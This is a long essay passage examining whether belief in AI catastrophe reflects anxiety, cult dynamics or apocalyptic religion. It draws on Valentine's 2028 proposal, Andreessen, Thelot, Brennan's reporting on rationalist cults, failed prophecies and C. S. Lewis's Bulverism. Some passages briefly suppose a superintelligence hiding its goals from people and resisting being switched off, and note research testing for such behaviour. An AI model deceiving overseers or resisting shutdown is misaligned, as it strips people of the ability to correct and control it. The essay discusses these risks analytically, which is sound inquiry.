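Valentine hoped to get around the problem by setting a date. He asked the community to agree in advance that if 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today," people would pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a set level. A friend of his had likened talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. If the friend was right, AI would always seem about to kill everyone, and there would always be a sensible explanation for why it hadn't yet.

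The proposal also reflects Valentine's view that fear has been a bad strategy. He argues that the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into donating, recruiting others or doing research. Frightening people makes sense if a house is burning, but if it is sinking into quicksand over decades, everyone ends up exhausted as well as trapped. The strategy may even have backfired, since he thinks CFAR's main contribution was arguably to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. He would prefer people to aim for a future they want, just as a parent who takes a toxic marker away from a toddler does better to offer a colorful whisk in its place.

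Valentine chose the date because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in a comment on *Consider chilling out in 2028* that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He roughly estimated that the test made no sense for 80 percent of the predictions people had registered. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, said he had thought the timeline was that short, but now put the chance at 50 percent by the end of 2028. He added that the authors' median forecasts, given in a footnote on the scenario's front page, were somewhat later than 2027. Another commenter noted that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence is coming, but not much evidence about how dangerous it will be.

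Valentine conceded much of this, saying that he had failed to engage with the predictions people had actually made and that agreeing on a date was messier than he had thought. He still wanted to know what people could observe by 2028 that would show whether the situation was getting worse or the community just kept feeling that it was. Much of the response was about evidence for longer timelines, which he said missed his point. He was more enthusiastic about a suggestion to use a standard questionnaire to measure the mood of people worried about AI, and to see whether those who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in the risk.

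In December 2026, with 13 months to go, AI's abilities don't feel much like they did in mid-2025. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, about three months before Valentine's post, it was around an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would be well over 300 hours by January 2028. One commenter in 2025 expected language models to stall before 2028, if they hadn't already, but so far they haven't.

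But Valentine also described his condition another way, saying he wanted people to reconsider if by 2028 they saw "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom." That fits December 2026 fairly well, since AI keeps getting more capable and there has been no catastrophe. METR's figures rule out the crudest version of the Shepard tone, in which only the alarm is rising, but Valentine never denied that AI was advancing. The figures don't measure how hard a superintelligence would be to control or how frightened anyone is. Someone who expects a catastrophe in the 2030s and someone who thinks the community is projecting its terror onto a real problem could both have predicted roughly what has happened so far.

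## The view that concern about AI works like a cult or an apocalyptic religion

Valentine describes a close community whose members keep alarming one another. Outsiders who notice this tend to call the community a cult. Yann LeCun spoke of "apocalyptic cults" and François Chollet of "eschatological cults" (eschatology is the part of a religion that deals with the end of the world). In the best-known version, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI risk "has developed into a cult" with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult."

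Critics who compare concern about AI to a cult or an apocalyptic religion may mean that believers are telling a religious story in technical language, that they belong to groups that control their members, or that they are the latest of many people to wrongly predict the end of the world. A critic could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Apocalyptic belief and control over members, for example, can each occur without the other.

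Andreessen writes that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve consideration on their merits. He argues that AI is code and isn't alive, so it has no goals and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. He then gives three explanations for why people disagree: some AI developers exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, some people are paid to worry, and the rest have joined a cult.

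In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs complained that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill us all. Jacobs sees no plausible way that it could, so he wasn't defending his own side. His complaint is a little unfair, because Andreessen does give an answer, the toaster argument, though it isn't a good one. A chess program protects its king without being alive. *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply to Andreessen, points out that nobody can currently rule out AI developing goals of its own. If the toaster argument fails, calling worried people a cult doesn't show that they're wrong.

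### The shape of the story

The comparison with religion is older than the current argument about extinction. The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both express alienation from the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. In the books he studied, by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others, the purified body is a machine into which people copy their minds. In a later book with the same title, Geraci (2010) describes how, in this vision, these minds go on to take over the cosmos and live forever.

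Those are all hopes. Geraci and Robinson (2019) wrote in the journal *Zygon* that some scientists and engineers "have engaged in religious work," but they too meant people who look forward to cyborgs and immortal uploaded minds. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everybody doesn't expect that future.

Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to fear. Thelot describes six stages that most stories about the end of the world go through, and matches each with something people say about AI:

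| Stage | In religion | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt and disappointing | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | A warning tells people to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine and collapse | Job losses and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet in a final crisis | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity |
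| Intervention | A divine figure saves the faithful | Researchers work out how to give AI the right goals |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom | Abundance, space travel and digital immortality |

Thelot also compares the superintelligence to the Antichrist, who deceives people by seeming good until he has power. Thelot concludes from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties."

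The table combines two groups of people. The first two rows and the last come from optimists, and only the row on existential risk describes AI doom belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, so his prediction stops at the fourth row. But the two groups overlap more than this division suggests. The writer Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026) that many advocates of AI safety expect a machine able either to kill everyone or to make us all immortal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, was a good thing that people should help bring about. A critic could say that he kept the religion and replaced heaven with hell, but his views would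 also have changed this way if he had found a serious flaw in the plan.

Almost any warning about a large danger that people can still avoid will fit this template, whether or not it is true. Thelot's examples of the intervention stage include scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. That story fits the template well, but asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to practice changing its course. A doctor's advice to quit smoking also has most of the stages, with a bad state of affairs, a warning, a few miserable weeks, a risk of death and a better life afterward.

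Some of the details also have explanations besides religion. Superintelligences in these stories deceive people, as the Antichrist does, but a storyteller could get that idea by reasoning, rightly or wrongly, that a machine has a reason to hide its goals if people would object to them and can switch it off.

Andreessen's comparison works less well than Thelot's. He copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism (the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society) and inserted AI into it in square brackets. The definition ends with a purified world in which believers are rewarded. Andreessen wrote "AI bans" for the purified world, but bans would leave people in roughly the world they have now. The only reward he suggested was that believers would be "acknowledged to have been correct all along."

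The closest match with religion is probably Roko's basilisk, from 2010. A LessWrong user named Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Others thought the AI resembled the God they had heard about in Sunday school. But the basilisk has little to do with the case for catastrophe, because its AI has the values its makers wanted and anyone who believed in it would have a reason to build it faster.

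The story of AI doom resembles religious stories about the end of the world, which can help explain why it spreads. People may accept it on less evidence because it feels familiar, and they may add details to make it more satisfying. A careful reader could therefore be most suspicious of the parts that make it a good story, such as a single villain, one decisive moment and a few heroes who understand what is at stake, and then ask what remains without them. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to thousands of unremarkable AI systems and eventually find that they can't take those decisions back. That forecast has no Antichrist or final battle, but someone could believe it for much the same reasons as the more dramatic version.

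Another comparison with religion is about how believers reason. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, describes one speaker's argument that believers invent a mechanism when asked how AI would cause doom, that religions make the same kind of error when they invent mechanisms without evidence, and that AI doom therefore resembles a new religion. The argument depends entirely on its first step, which is Hamiel's complaint that believers can't say how doom would happen. If the complaint is true, it is a good objection even without the comparison to religion. The resemblance disappears if believers can describe a mechanism and give evidence for it.

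Some writers also apply the comparison to people who want AI to arrive sooner. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* calls Andreessen's manifesto "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress" and counts 113 uses of "we believe" in it. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love." The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that both camps belong to one secular religion. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, whose followers hope to overcome the limits of the human body, and effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. In the Religion News Service article, Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture and the freezing of dead bodies to resurrection. Torres also describes the argument between believers in doom and their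 opponents as a family dispute.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL idea "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Brennan objects that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, not to kill everyone or make them immortal. Even if the religious comparison is right, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Torres, one of the comparison's best-known proponents, told Religion News Service that trying to build the promised utopia will end in human extinction.

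### Life inside the groups

Andreessen wrote that the AI risk cult has "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs." He linked to a former insider's account of life around CFAR, which Valentine co-founded, but his essay doesn't describe any of the behaviors. It doesn't cover who gives the orders, what happens to people who disagree, or how hard it is to leave.

Better evidence appeared two years later in Asterisk magazine. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, interviewed ten people associated with various groups in or near the rationalist community, and estimated that it had hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have been harmless, but three were not:

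- The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists, have been linked to six violent deaths. They held that a person should always escalate when threatened, which they derived from an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally.
- Leverage Research set out to develop a complete theory of psychology. Many of its researchers came to believe in demons and magic, and rival factions ended up fighting each other with occult rituals.
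- Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader taught that people make all their choices for hidden selfish reasons, and one former member needed a long time to trust anyone again.

The journalist Max Read, writing about the Zizians from outside the community, likewise calls rationalism "a breeding ground for so many cult-like objects."

Brennan found most of the features people usually associate with cults. Researchers at Leverage lived together, mostly dated and made friends within the group, and relied on it for meals, transportation and therapy. Some were helpless when they left. When a follower objected to his behavior, the leader of Black Lotus would ask several others for their opinion, then send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Members of the worst groups spent their days talking about each other's psychology. One person remembered tense ten-hour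 discussions of whether eating the last chip was a sign that someone would betray their comrades.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, gave Brennan an explanation for the deference. She said that rationalists learn to distrust ordinary experts, and that some then discover they aren't very good at thinking for themselves and look for someone who is. "They do outsource their thinking to others," Taylor said, "but not to the typical authorities."

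Most of the people Brennan interviewed insisted that the groups went wrong mainly because of what they believed, and that manipulation and isolation only made things worse. But the beliefs they blamed were about decision theory, demons and human selfishness. Belief in the danger from AI mattered because it raised the stakes. If humanity is about to go extinct, it is hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist, and many people who feel this way don't have the skills or the mental health to work on AI safety. Some attach themselves to any project that might help. Others spend years trying to repair their own minds so that they can be useful, which makes them easy to exploit. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that when everything has enormous meaning, a gunfight with the police can seem about as important as an argument over the dishes.

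People who spread the belief in AI doom should take this finding seriously. But it is about what can happen to people after they come to believe it, and doesn't show that a cult persuaded them.

The same belief can also help people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a group home for talented young rationalists. He would lie in bed in the morning and tell himself that the entire future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned, and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Brennan thinks groups like Benton House stayed healthy because their members did things in the outside world that could succeed or fail. The same pattern held even within Leverage, where a team developing a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that analyzed each other.

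Brennan calls the rest of the rationalist community "remarkably functional" and says that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult, since he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Brennan is not a neutral observer, having interviewed former partners and the father of their child's best friend. An outsider might have been harsher, but probably wouldn't have gotten such frank interviews. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. But nobody has worked out how often other communities of this size produce abusive groups, which is a larger gap than Brennan's lack of neutrality.

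Even if the rationalist community were cultish, that would explain only a small part of the belief in AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades in universities and at Google, and Senator Ted Cruz became alarmed without following a guru. People who become worried after seeing Hinton on television haven't joined a group, and they can stop believing without losing their home or friends.

Social circles do matter when counting opinions. Brennan points out that people judge whether a belief is reasonable by checking with those around them, so someone who meets only a few believers and no skeptics can end up accepting nonsense. The Bay Area can have a milder version of this without anyone intending it. If twenty researchers learned about AI risk on the same forum, go to the same parties and all put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they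 had each reached that figure separately. The same applies to twenty investors who share a social circle and all put the chance at zero.

Those parties don't sound much like a cult's, though. Brennan told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct, because some worked at AI companies and others thought nobody should. Cults usually expel people for much smaller disagreements.

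In April 2026 the accusation grew to include responsibility for violence. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, hurting nobody, and police later arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's offices. He faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. According to Religion News Service, he feared that AI would cause human extinction and had named Yudkowsky as an influence, and his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. On the day of the attack, Andreessen posted a picture of Charles Manson and wrote that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence.

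Manson told his followers to kill people, whereas Yudkowsky responded to the attack by saying that "only law can prevent extinction," and most other advocates of AI safety condemned it too. Nothing in the report suggests that a group directed the suspect. Brennan describes a comparable case, a man accused of murdering a witness against several Zizians, who seems to have had little contact with their leader beyond reading her blog. If the accusations are true, both men acted on ideas they had picked up from a distance, which gives people who warn of extinction a reason to be very clear about what they don't want anyone to do. But "cult" is a poor description of this, and violence by a believer doesn't make the belief false, just as crimes committed on behalf of animals don't show that animals feel no pain.

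### Two hundred wrong dates

Wikipedia lists dates on which people expected the world to end, and Thelot puts the total at more than 200 predictions. Every one whose date has passed was wrong, and some people infer that predictions of AI doom will be wrong too. *Memetic Judo #1*, a guide to answering this argument, concedes that it is valid but considers it weak, partly because of survivorship bias, since nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction.

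An example shows how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 planets, each of which has had 200 prophets of extinction. Suppose first that the prophets are always wrong. All 1,000 planets survive, and the historians on each one record 200 failures and no successes. Now suppose that each prophecy has a 1 percent chance of being right. The chance that a planet survives all 200 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13 percent, so roughly 134 planets are left. Their historians also record 200 failures and no successes. The historians can't tell from their records which kind of universe they live in. (Philosophers disagree about whether they should treat the mere fact that they are alive as evidence for the safer one.)

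But this only applies to predictions that everyone will die. Most of the entries on Thelot's list are religious, and many religious prophets predicted events that survivors would have noticed. For example, followers of the preacher William Miller calculated from the Bible that Christ would return on October 22, 1844, and thousands of Americans believed them. If they had been right, many people would have lived to see it. Failures like this are evidence that calculating dates from scripture doesn't work.

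The list also shows how readily people predict the end of the world, and how sure of it they can be. If all you know about such a prediction is that somebody made it, it is probably wrong. But once you know how they arrived at it, the failures of people who used other methods matter much less, just as the poor record of rain dances doesn't count against weather forecasts.

Marc Andreessen argues that the belief in AI catastrophe is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. These are good questions, and replying only that he can't prove AI is safe doesn't answer them. Researchers can't run an experiment to see whether AI would kill everyone, but they can test several steps in the argument on systems that aren't powerful enough to kill anyone. The followers of William Miller, who expected Christ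 to return around 1843, had no comparable way to test their belief. Researchers can check whether AI models pursue goals their makers didn't intend, whether they resist being switched off, and whether these problems get better or worse as the models become more capable.

Prophets change their predicted dates, just as forecasters do. Miller first expected Christ by March 1844 and adopted a later date after that one passed. A forecaster can be told from a prophet by whether something in the world prompted the change, or only the passing of the date.

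*Memetic Judo #1* also includes a list by Will Petillo of doomsday warnings that had wide support among experts. Petillo counts overpopulation as a false alarm, and the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have so far averted or reduced. This comparison is more relevant than Thelot's, but it has only four cases, which Petillo listed from memory. He also overstates the claim that such warnings usually involve threats to human existence. Losing the ozone layer would have been terrible, but it probably wouldn't have killed everyone. The list is better evidence that experts can spot a large danger early than that they can spot a threat of extinction.

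The ozone layer also shows why counting false alarms is difficult. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, so the worst never happened. Someone who knew only the warning and the outcome might think the scientists had panicked. The Y2K computer bug, one of the scares that Valentine's parents lived through, is a harder case because people still argue about how bad it would have been if programmers hadn't spent years fixing it.

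Critics who compare fears about AI with earlier fears about technology face another selection problem. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics about technologies such as electric lighting, cars and radio. Jacobs asks in the margin whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm and, if so, where those people are in the archive. One was Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain did not ban asbestos until 1999. Collecting only mistaken warnings makes pessimism look foolish, and collecting only correct warnings that were ignored would bias the picture the other way. To draw a lesson from the past, a critic would have to show that false alarms outnumber justified warnings in a set of cases that wasn't chosen to prove the point.

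People who believe in AI catastrophe also like to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story proves only that a distinguished scientist can be wrong about what is impossible. Scientists are right about plenty of other things they call impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

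The most relevant failed predictions may be those of AI researchers. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Researchers later made similar promises that also went unmet. For a long time this was a good reason to doubt anyone who said that superintelligence was coming soon. It is a weaker reason in 2026, when METR's measurements show AI systems completing tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. Simon was also wrong only about when such machines would arrive, which has no bearing on whether people will be able to control them.

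## The reply that the cause of a belief does not decide its truth

Even if everyone who fears an AI catastrophe is anxious, traumatized or in something like a cult, AI could still kill everybody. People who defend AI doom belief often make this point, and some of them use the word "Bulverism", which the Narnia author C. S. Lewis invented for an argument about religion. In his essay *Bulverism*, Lewis objected to people who dismissed Christianity by explaining why Christians believe it. He published a short version in a magazine in March 1941. According to a reader's comment on Brenton Dickieson's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, he read a longer version to the Socratic Club, an Oxford debating society, in February 1944.

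### Doing the sum

Lewis complained that followers of Freud and Marx had stopped asking whether beliefs were true. If a hundred people think Elizabeth I was a great queen, the Freudian says they think so because they all have a mother complex. If they think freedom is good, the Marxist says they think so because it makes their class richer. Lewis asked whether such causes taint all thoughts or only some, and whether a tainted thought must be untrue. If all thoughts are tainted and therefore untrue, so are Freudianism and Marxism. If a tainted thought can still be true, the Freudian hasn't refuted anyone by pointing out the taint. The only sensible position is that only some thoughts are tainted, but then the Freudian needs a way to tell which.

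Lewis didn't think that looking at people's wishes could show whether their beliefs are true, since some of the things we would like to believe must be true. Suppose he does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the figures, because examining his psychology won't settle the question. His psychology matters only if the arithmetic is wrong. They can then reasonably ask what made him so bad at arithmetic, and a secret wish to be rich may be the answer. Lewis's rule is to show that someone is wrong before explaining why.

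C. S. Lewis named the habit of explaining why people are wrong without first showing that they are wrong after Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy of five. Ezekiel hears his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to make the mistake. The father is right about triangles, even though being a man may have something to do with why he insists on it.

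Judging whether a belief in AI catastrophe is true requires checking the steps of the argument for it. Someone who suspects that fear produced a researcher's p(doom) would start by asking whether very capable systems are likely to have goals that differ from ours, and whether they would resist correction. If the answers showed that the researcher's estimate was far too high, it would then be worth asking whether fear explained the error.

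### Causes and reasons

Toward the end of the essay, Lewis distinguishes causes, which are mindless events, from reasons, which come from axioms and inferences. Bulverists try to show that other people's beliefs have only causes, while their own have reasons. But Lewis also says that a belief is "worthless" if causes can account for it entirely, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use his essay as a defense. If a critic could trace someone's fear of AI entirely to a miserable childhood, Lewis would apparently have to agree that the belief was worthless. He introduced this principle to argue that human reason can't have come from nature alone and so must come from God.

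The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked that argument in 1948, after Lewis developed it in *Miracles*. Her main criticism, as *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) summarizes it, was that explaining a belief by its grounds and explaining it by its causes are different and don't compete. Lewis revised the chapter in response and distinguished two senses of the word "because." It gives a cause in "the lights went out because a fuse blew" and a ground for belief in "a fuse must have blown, because the lights are out."

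Anscombe's point is more useful to believers in AI doom than Lewis's original distinction. Someone whose fear began with a film can agree with everything a psychologist says about that fear and still ask what is wrong with the argument. But Anscombe also accepted that we should doubt a belief when we know it came from something notorious for producing unreasonable beliefs. Many critics think anxiety is such a cause. If they are right, they may have a good debunking argument, which would weaken the case for the belief without showing it is false.

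### The genetic fallacy

Before Lewis wrote, philosophers already had a name for the more general mistake, the genetic fallacy. It means concluding that a belief is true or false merely from how it came to be held. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s and cites a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel for its original, narrower meaning, which was confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. For instance, the chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves in experiments.

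The term now covers beliefs of every kind, and textbooks disagree about whether it includes praising a belief for its origin as well as condemning it. Klement thinks both can be fallacious. He imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that she can't win otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position cost her campaign money instead, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make her right. Similarly, Jacob Coxon's decision to give up equity is good evidence of sincerity, but very little evidence about whether AI will kill us.

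Klement thinks that the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant to whether it is true. If someone with good eyesight looks at a mat in daylight and believes there is a cat on it, there probably is. Arguing from a bad origin to falsehood is much harder. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic has to show that it came from a source that is wrong much more often than it is right. One of Klement's examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

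A critic might argue that a prediction of disaster is usually false when anxiety produced it, because most of the disasters that anxious people dread never happen. For example, a nervous passenger who is sure that the plane will crash is almost always wrong. But we know this from records of flights and crashes, and there are no such records for superintelligence. An AI catastrophe may be as unlikely as a plane crash, but showing that requires evidence about AI. The argument is also weak against someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, since that person already thinks it probably won't happen.

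Sigmund Freud was more careful than the Freudians Lewis had in mind. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he defined an illusion as a belief in which a wish is a prominent motive, and added that illusions need not be false. For example, a middle-class girl may have the illusion that a prince will marry her, and a few princes have married such girls. Freud called religious doctrines illusions in this sense and said he wasn't trying to assess whether they were true. He clearly didn't believe them, though, and found it suspicious that they described the world just as people would wish it to be.

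Few people wish for a machine to kill them, so Freud's theory explains disbelief in AI catastrophe more easily than belief in it. Valentine does come close to suggesting such a wish in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, where he describes people in his community as "excited and transfixed by the horror."

### Is the trauma hypothesis Bulverism?

One reader told Valentine that his idea about early trauma was too much like Bulverism for their taste. Valentine had to look the word up, and replied that he was pretty sure he didn't mean that. Another commenter, who had also looked it up, tested the charge by writing out the form of the fallacy:

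1. Someone argues that doom is plausible.
2. A critic assumes that they must be wrong because of their trauma, fear or fixation.
3. The critic concludes that the argument is flawed.

The commenter thought that Valentine's post went further by implying that traumatized people can't evaluate the argument either. They considered this close to gaslighting (manipulating someone into doubting their own grasp of reality), even if Valentine meant well. They also pointed out that people outside LessWrong make the same argument, and asked how trauma among LessWrong users could make it wrong.

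The second step doesn't describe Valentine very well. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he grants that there is "some sound logic" in what believers say, and he writes that he isn't sure the trauma story is true. He asks people to deal with the feeling of doom differently, not to ignore the problem. He is like a friend who sees that Lewis did his accounts in a panic and suggests going through them again when he is calmer.

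But Valentine also says that AI doom is "probably not as dire as it always seems." To know that an estimate of 20 percent is too high, he would need either some idea of the right figure or a measurement of how much frightened people overestimate. He offers neither, and relies mostly on psychology and the record of earlier scares. He even says he feels no need to learn more about the arguments for doom, though after his years at CFAR he presumably knew many of them already. So the charge of Bulverism is fair against his claim that people exaggerate the danger, though not against his suggestion that they check whether they do.

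Another reader, in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, said that even if the predictions were distorted, they couldn't think of a reason to single out trauma as the cause. Lewis's rule doesn't provide one either. It permits a psychological explanation once someone has found a mistake, but many mistakes don't have an interesting psychological explanation. For example, people often misjudge how fast a technology will develop, and nobody attributes those mistakes to events in their infancy.

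### Explaining disbelief

Lewis called Bulverism a "truly democratic game" because everyone can play it. A comfortable Victorian parson may have had a motive for telling poor workers that heaven would reward them, but modern people may equally have a motive for denying that anyone will judge them after death. We can't tell from either motive whether Christianity is true.

People who believe in AI doom also offer psychological explanations for their opponents' views. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* is a dialogue from soon after Britain's AI summit of November 2023 between Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients who work on AI safety. They discuss why so many people don't take the danger seriously.

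Ivanov and Meindertsma think much of the disbelief in AI catastrophe is denial. Ivanov's mother told him she wanted to believe he was wrong, and Meindertsma keeps meeting people who would rather not look into the subject because it sounds so bad. Meindertsma explains this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that conflict. He argues that you would believe him if he said he would eat cornflakes tomorrow, because nothing else in your life would have to change. You would resist the idea that flying spirits will murder you in your sleep, he says, because accepting it would change almost everything. The example rather works against him, since people don't believe in murderous flying spirits mainly because there is no evidence for them.

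Ivanov's best example is the war in Ukraine. He lived in Russia before the 2022 invasion, and says that only "weirdos, crazy people" thought it would happen, while normal people called the troop movements saber-rattling. His story shows that a prediction can sound insane to almost everyone and still come true. But people dismissed as crazy also predict wars that never start, and hardly anyone talks about those predictions afterward.

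Meindertsma also borrows an idea from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that people protect themselves with layers of "cope." They deny that superintelligence will ever exist, then that it will come soon, then that it will have goals and act on them. Meindertsma adds the view that it would be fine for AI to replace us, which he attributes to the computer scientist Richard Sutton among others. Any of these views could be a way of coping or a considered opinion, and calling one cope doesn't answer the reasons someone has given for it. Meindertsma remarks on how varied the skeptics' arguments are, but people can disagree with a five-step argument at any of its steps.

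Meindertsma and Ivanov are better than most Bulverists because they admit what they are doing. They say in an opening note that they are both doomers, that optimists have strong and valid arguments, and that a pair of skeptics could find plenty of delusions among doomers. They also apply the method to themselves. Ivanov says that he is somewhat anxious by temperament, and that it flatters his ego to belong to a group of very smart people working on what may be the world's most important problem. Meindertsma wonders whether AI's threat to his software company influences him.

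Even believers face conflicting pressures. Meindertsma says more people than ever have thought him a lunatic since he took up AI safety. Ivanov thinks superhuman AI might be two years away, but feels a strong incentive to tell outsiders ten years. So some believers probably sound calmer than they are, while others, as Andrew Ng suspects, exaggerate because alarm gets attention.

Money can also explain either view. A company that sells AI has a reason to think its products are safe, and an investor in AI has a reason to dislike rules that would slow the industry. Marc Andreessen, who calls AI risk a cult, invests in AI. If that doesn't make him wrong, a PauseAI member's anxiety doesn't make the member wrong either.

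Psychology alone therefore favors neither side, because anyone can come up with an unflattering story about their opponents. One side may still be much more biased than the other, but finding out would require measuring people on both sides, which a dialogue between two believers can't do. If the stories cancel out, that doesn't make the chance of catastrophe 50 percent. People still have to judge what probability the arguments support.

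### Andrew Ng's letter

Ng's letter in The Batch is a good test of Lewis's rule, because Ng offers a psychological explanation and also says that such explanations shouldn't decide the matter. The incentives he lists include attention, investment and the chance to hold back competitors. He says a developer can also pose as a savior by promising that its own AI will be safe, and a legislator can do the same by promising a law. Someone who sells AI compliance services gains from more rules, and Ng sees this conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed California safety law.

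He then says that he empathizes more easily with people when he understands their motives, and that his own sympathies are strongly with the AI community and open source. This is more generous than most writing about doomers.

Even so, Ng assumes that the fears are mistaken. In the subtitle he asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers," and he opens by saying that scenarios of AI taking over are based less on science than on science fiction. He doesn't argue for this anywhere in the letter. He cites his previous Halloween letter for the claim that exaggerated fears do real harm, but that claim also assumes the fears are exaggerated. He asks why people made a mistake without first showing that they made one, which Lewis warned against.

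Ng could fairly reply that he has argued against these fears elsewhere for years and that a short letter can't repeat everything. In that case, readers should look up those arguments and judge him by them. The letter itself may help someone who already agrees with Ng understand why others don't, but it gives a worried reader no reason to worry less.

Ng's explanations of alarmists' beliefs could also be applied to his own, but that wouldn't show that he is wrong about AI. He runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, so lighter regulation suits him, and open-source developers praise him for defending them. Commitment and consistency bias, which he applies to alarmists, would explain his view just as well, since he has dismissed extinction fears in public for so many years that changing his mind would be embarrassing.

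### Limits of the reply

Refuting a bad argument against belief in AI doom doesn't support the belief. Wrongly accusing Lewis of wishful thinking about his bank balance doesn't change the balance. Someone who raises their p(doom) because they read a silly diagnosis of doomers is also making a mistake.

The reply also doesn't apply to critics who have already addressed the argument. *Lewis's Famous Essay on Bulverism* (2010), a blog post, uses Lewis to criticize atheist writers for spending three chapters on psychological explanation. But it accepts that psychology becomes relevant if they first give their arguments against Christianity and are then asked how so many smart people could believe it. Critics of belief in AI catastrophe face the same question. If the case for catastrophe is as weak as they say, they should have some idea why Geoffrey Hinton accepts it, and explaining his mistake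 would make their position more believable.

Andreessen's toaster argument fails, but he did try to answer the case for AI catastrophe and can't be accused of refusing to.

Lewis's rule is harder to follow with AI than with a bank account. Everyone can agree on the sum of a column of figures, but Hinton and Yann LeCun have both thought about the danger from AI for years and still disagree. If critics had to wait until believers admitted they were wrong, they could never discuss psychology, and Meindertsma and Ivanov could never discuss denial. A more practical rule would be for critics to give reasons for thinking the danger is small that don't rely on the believers' psychology.

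Sometimes people have no sum to check and can rely only on testimony. Lewis could show people his accounts, but if he had only told them that he was rich, they would have had good reason to ask whether he tended to exaggerate.

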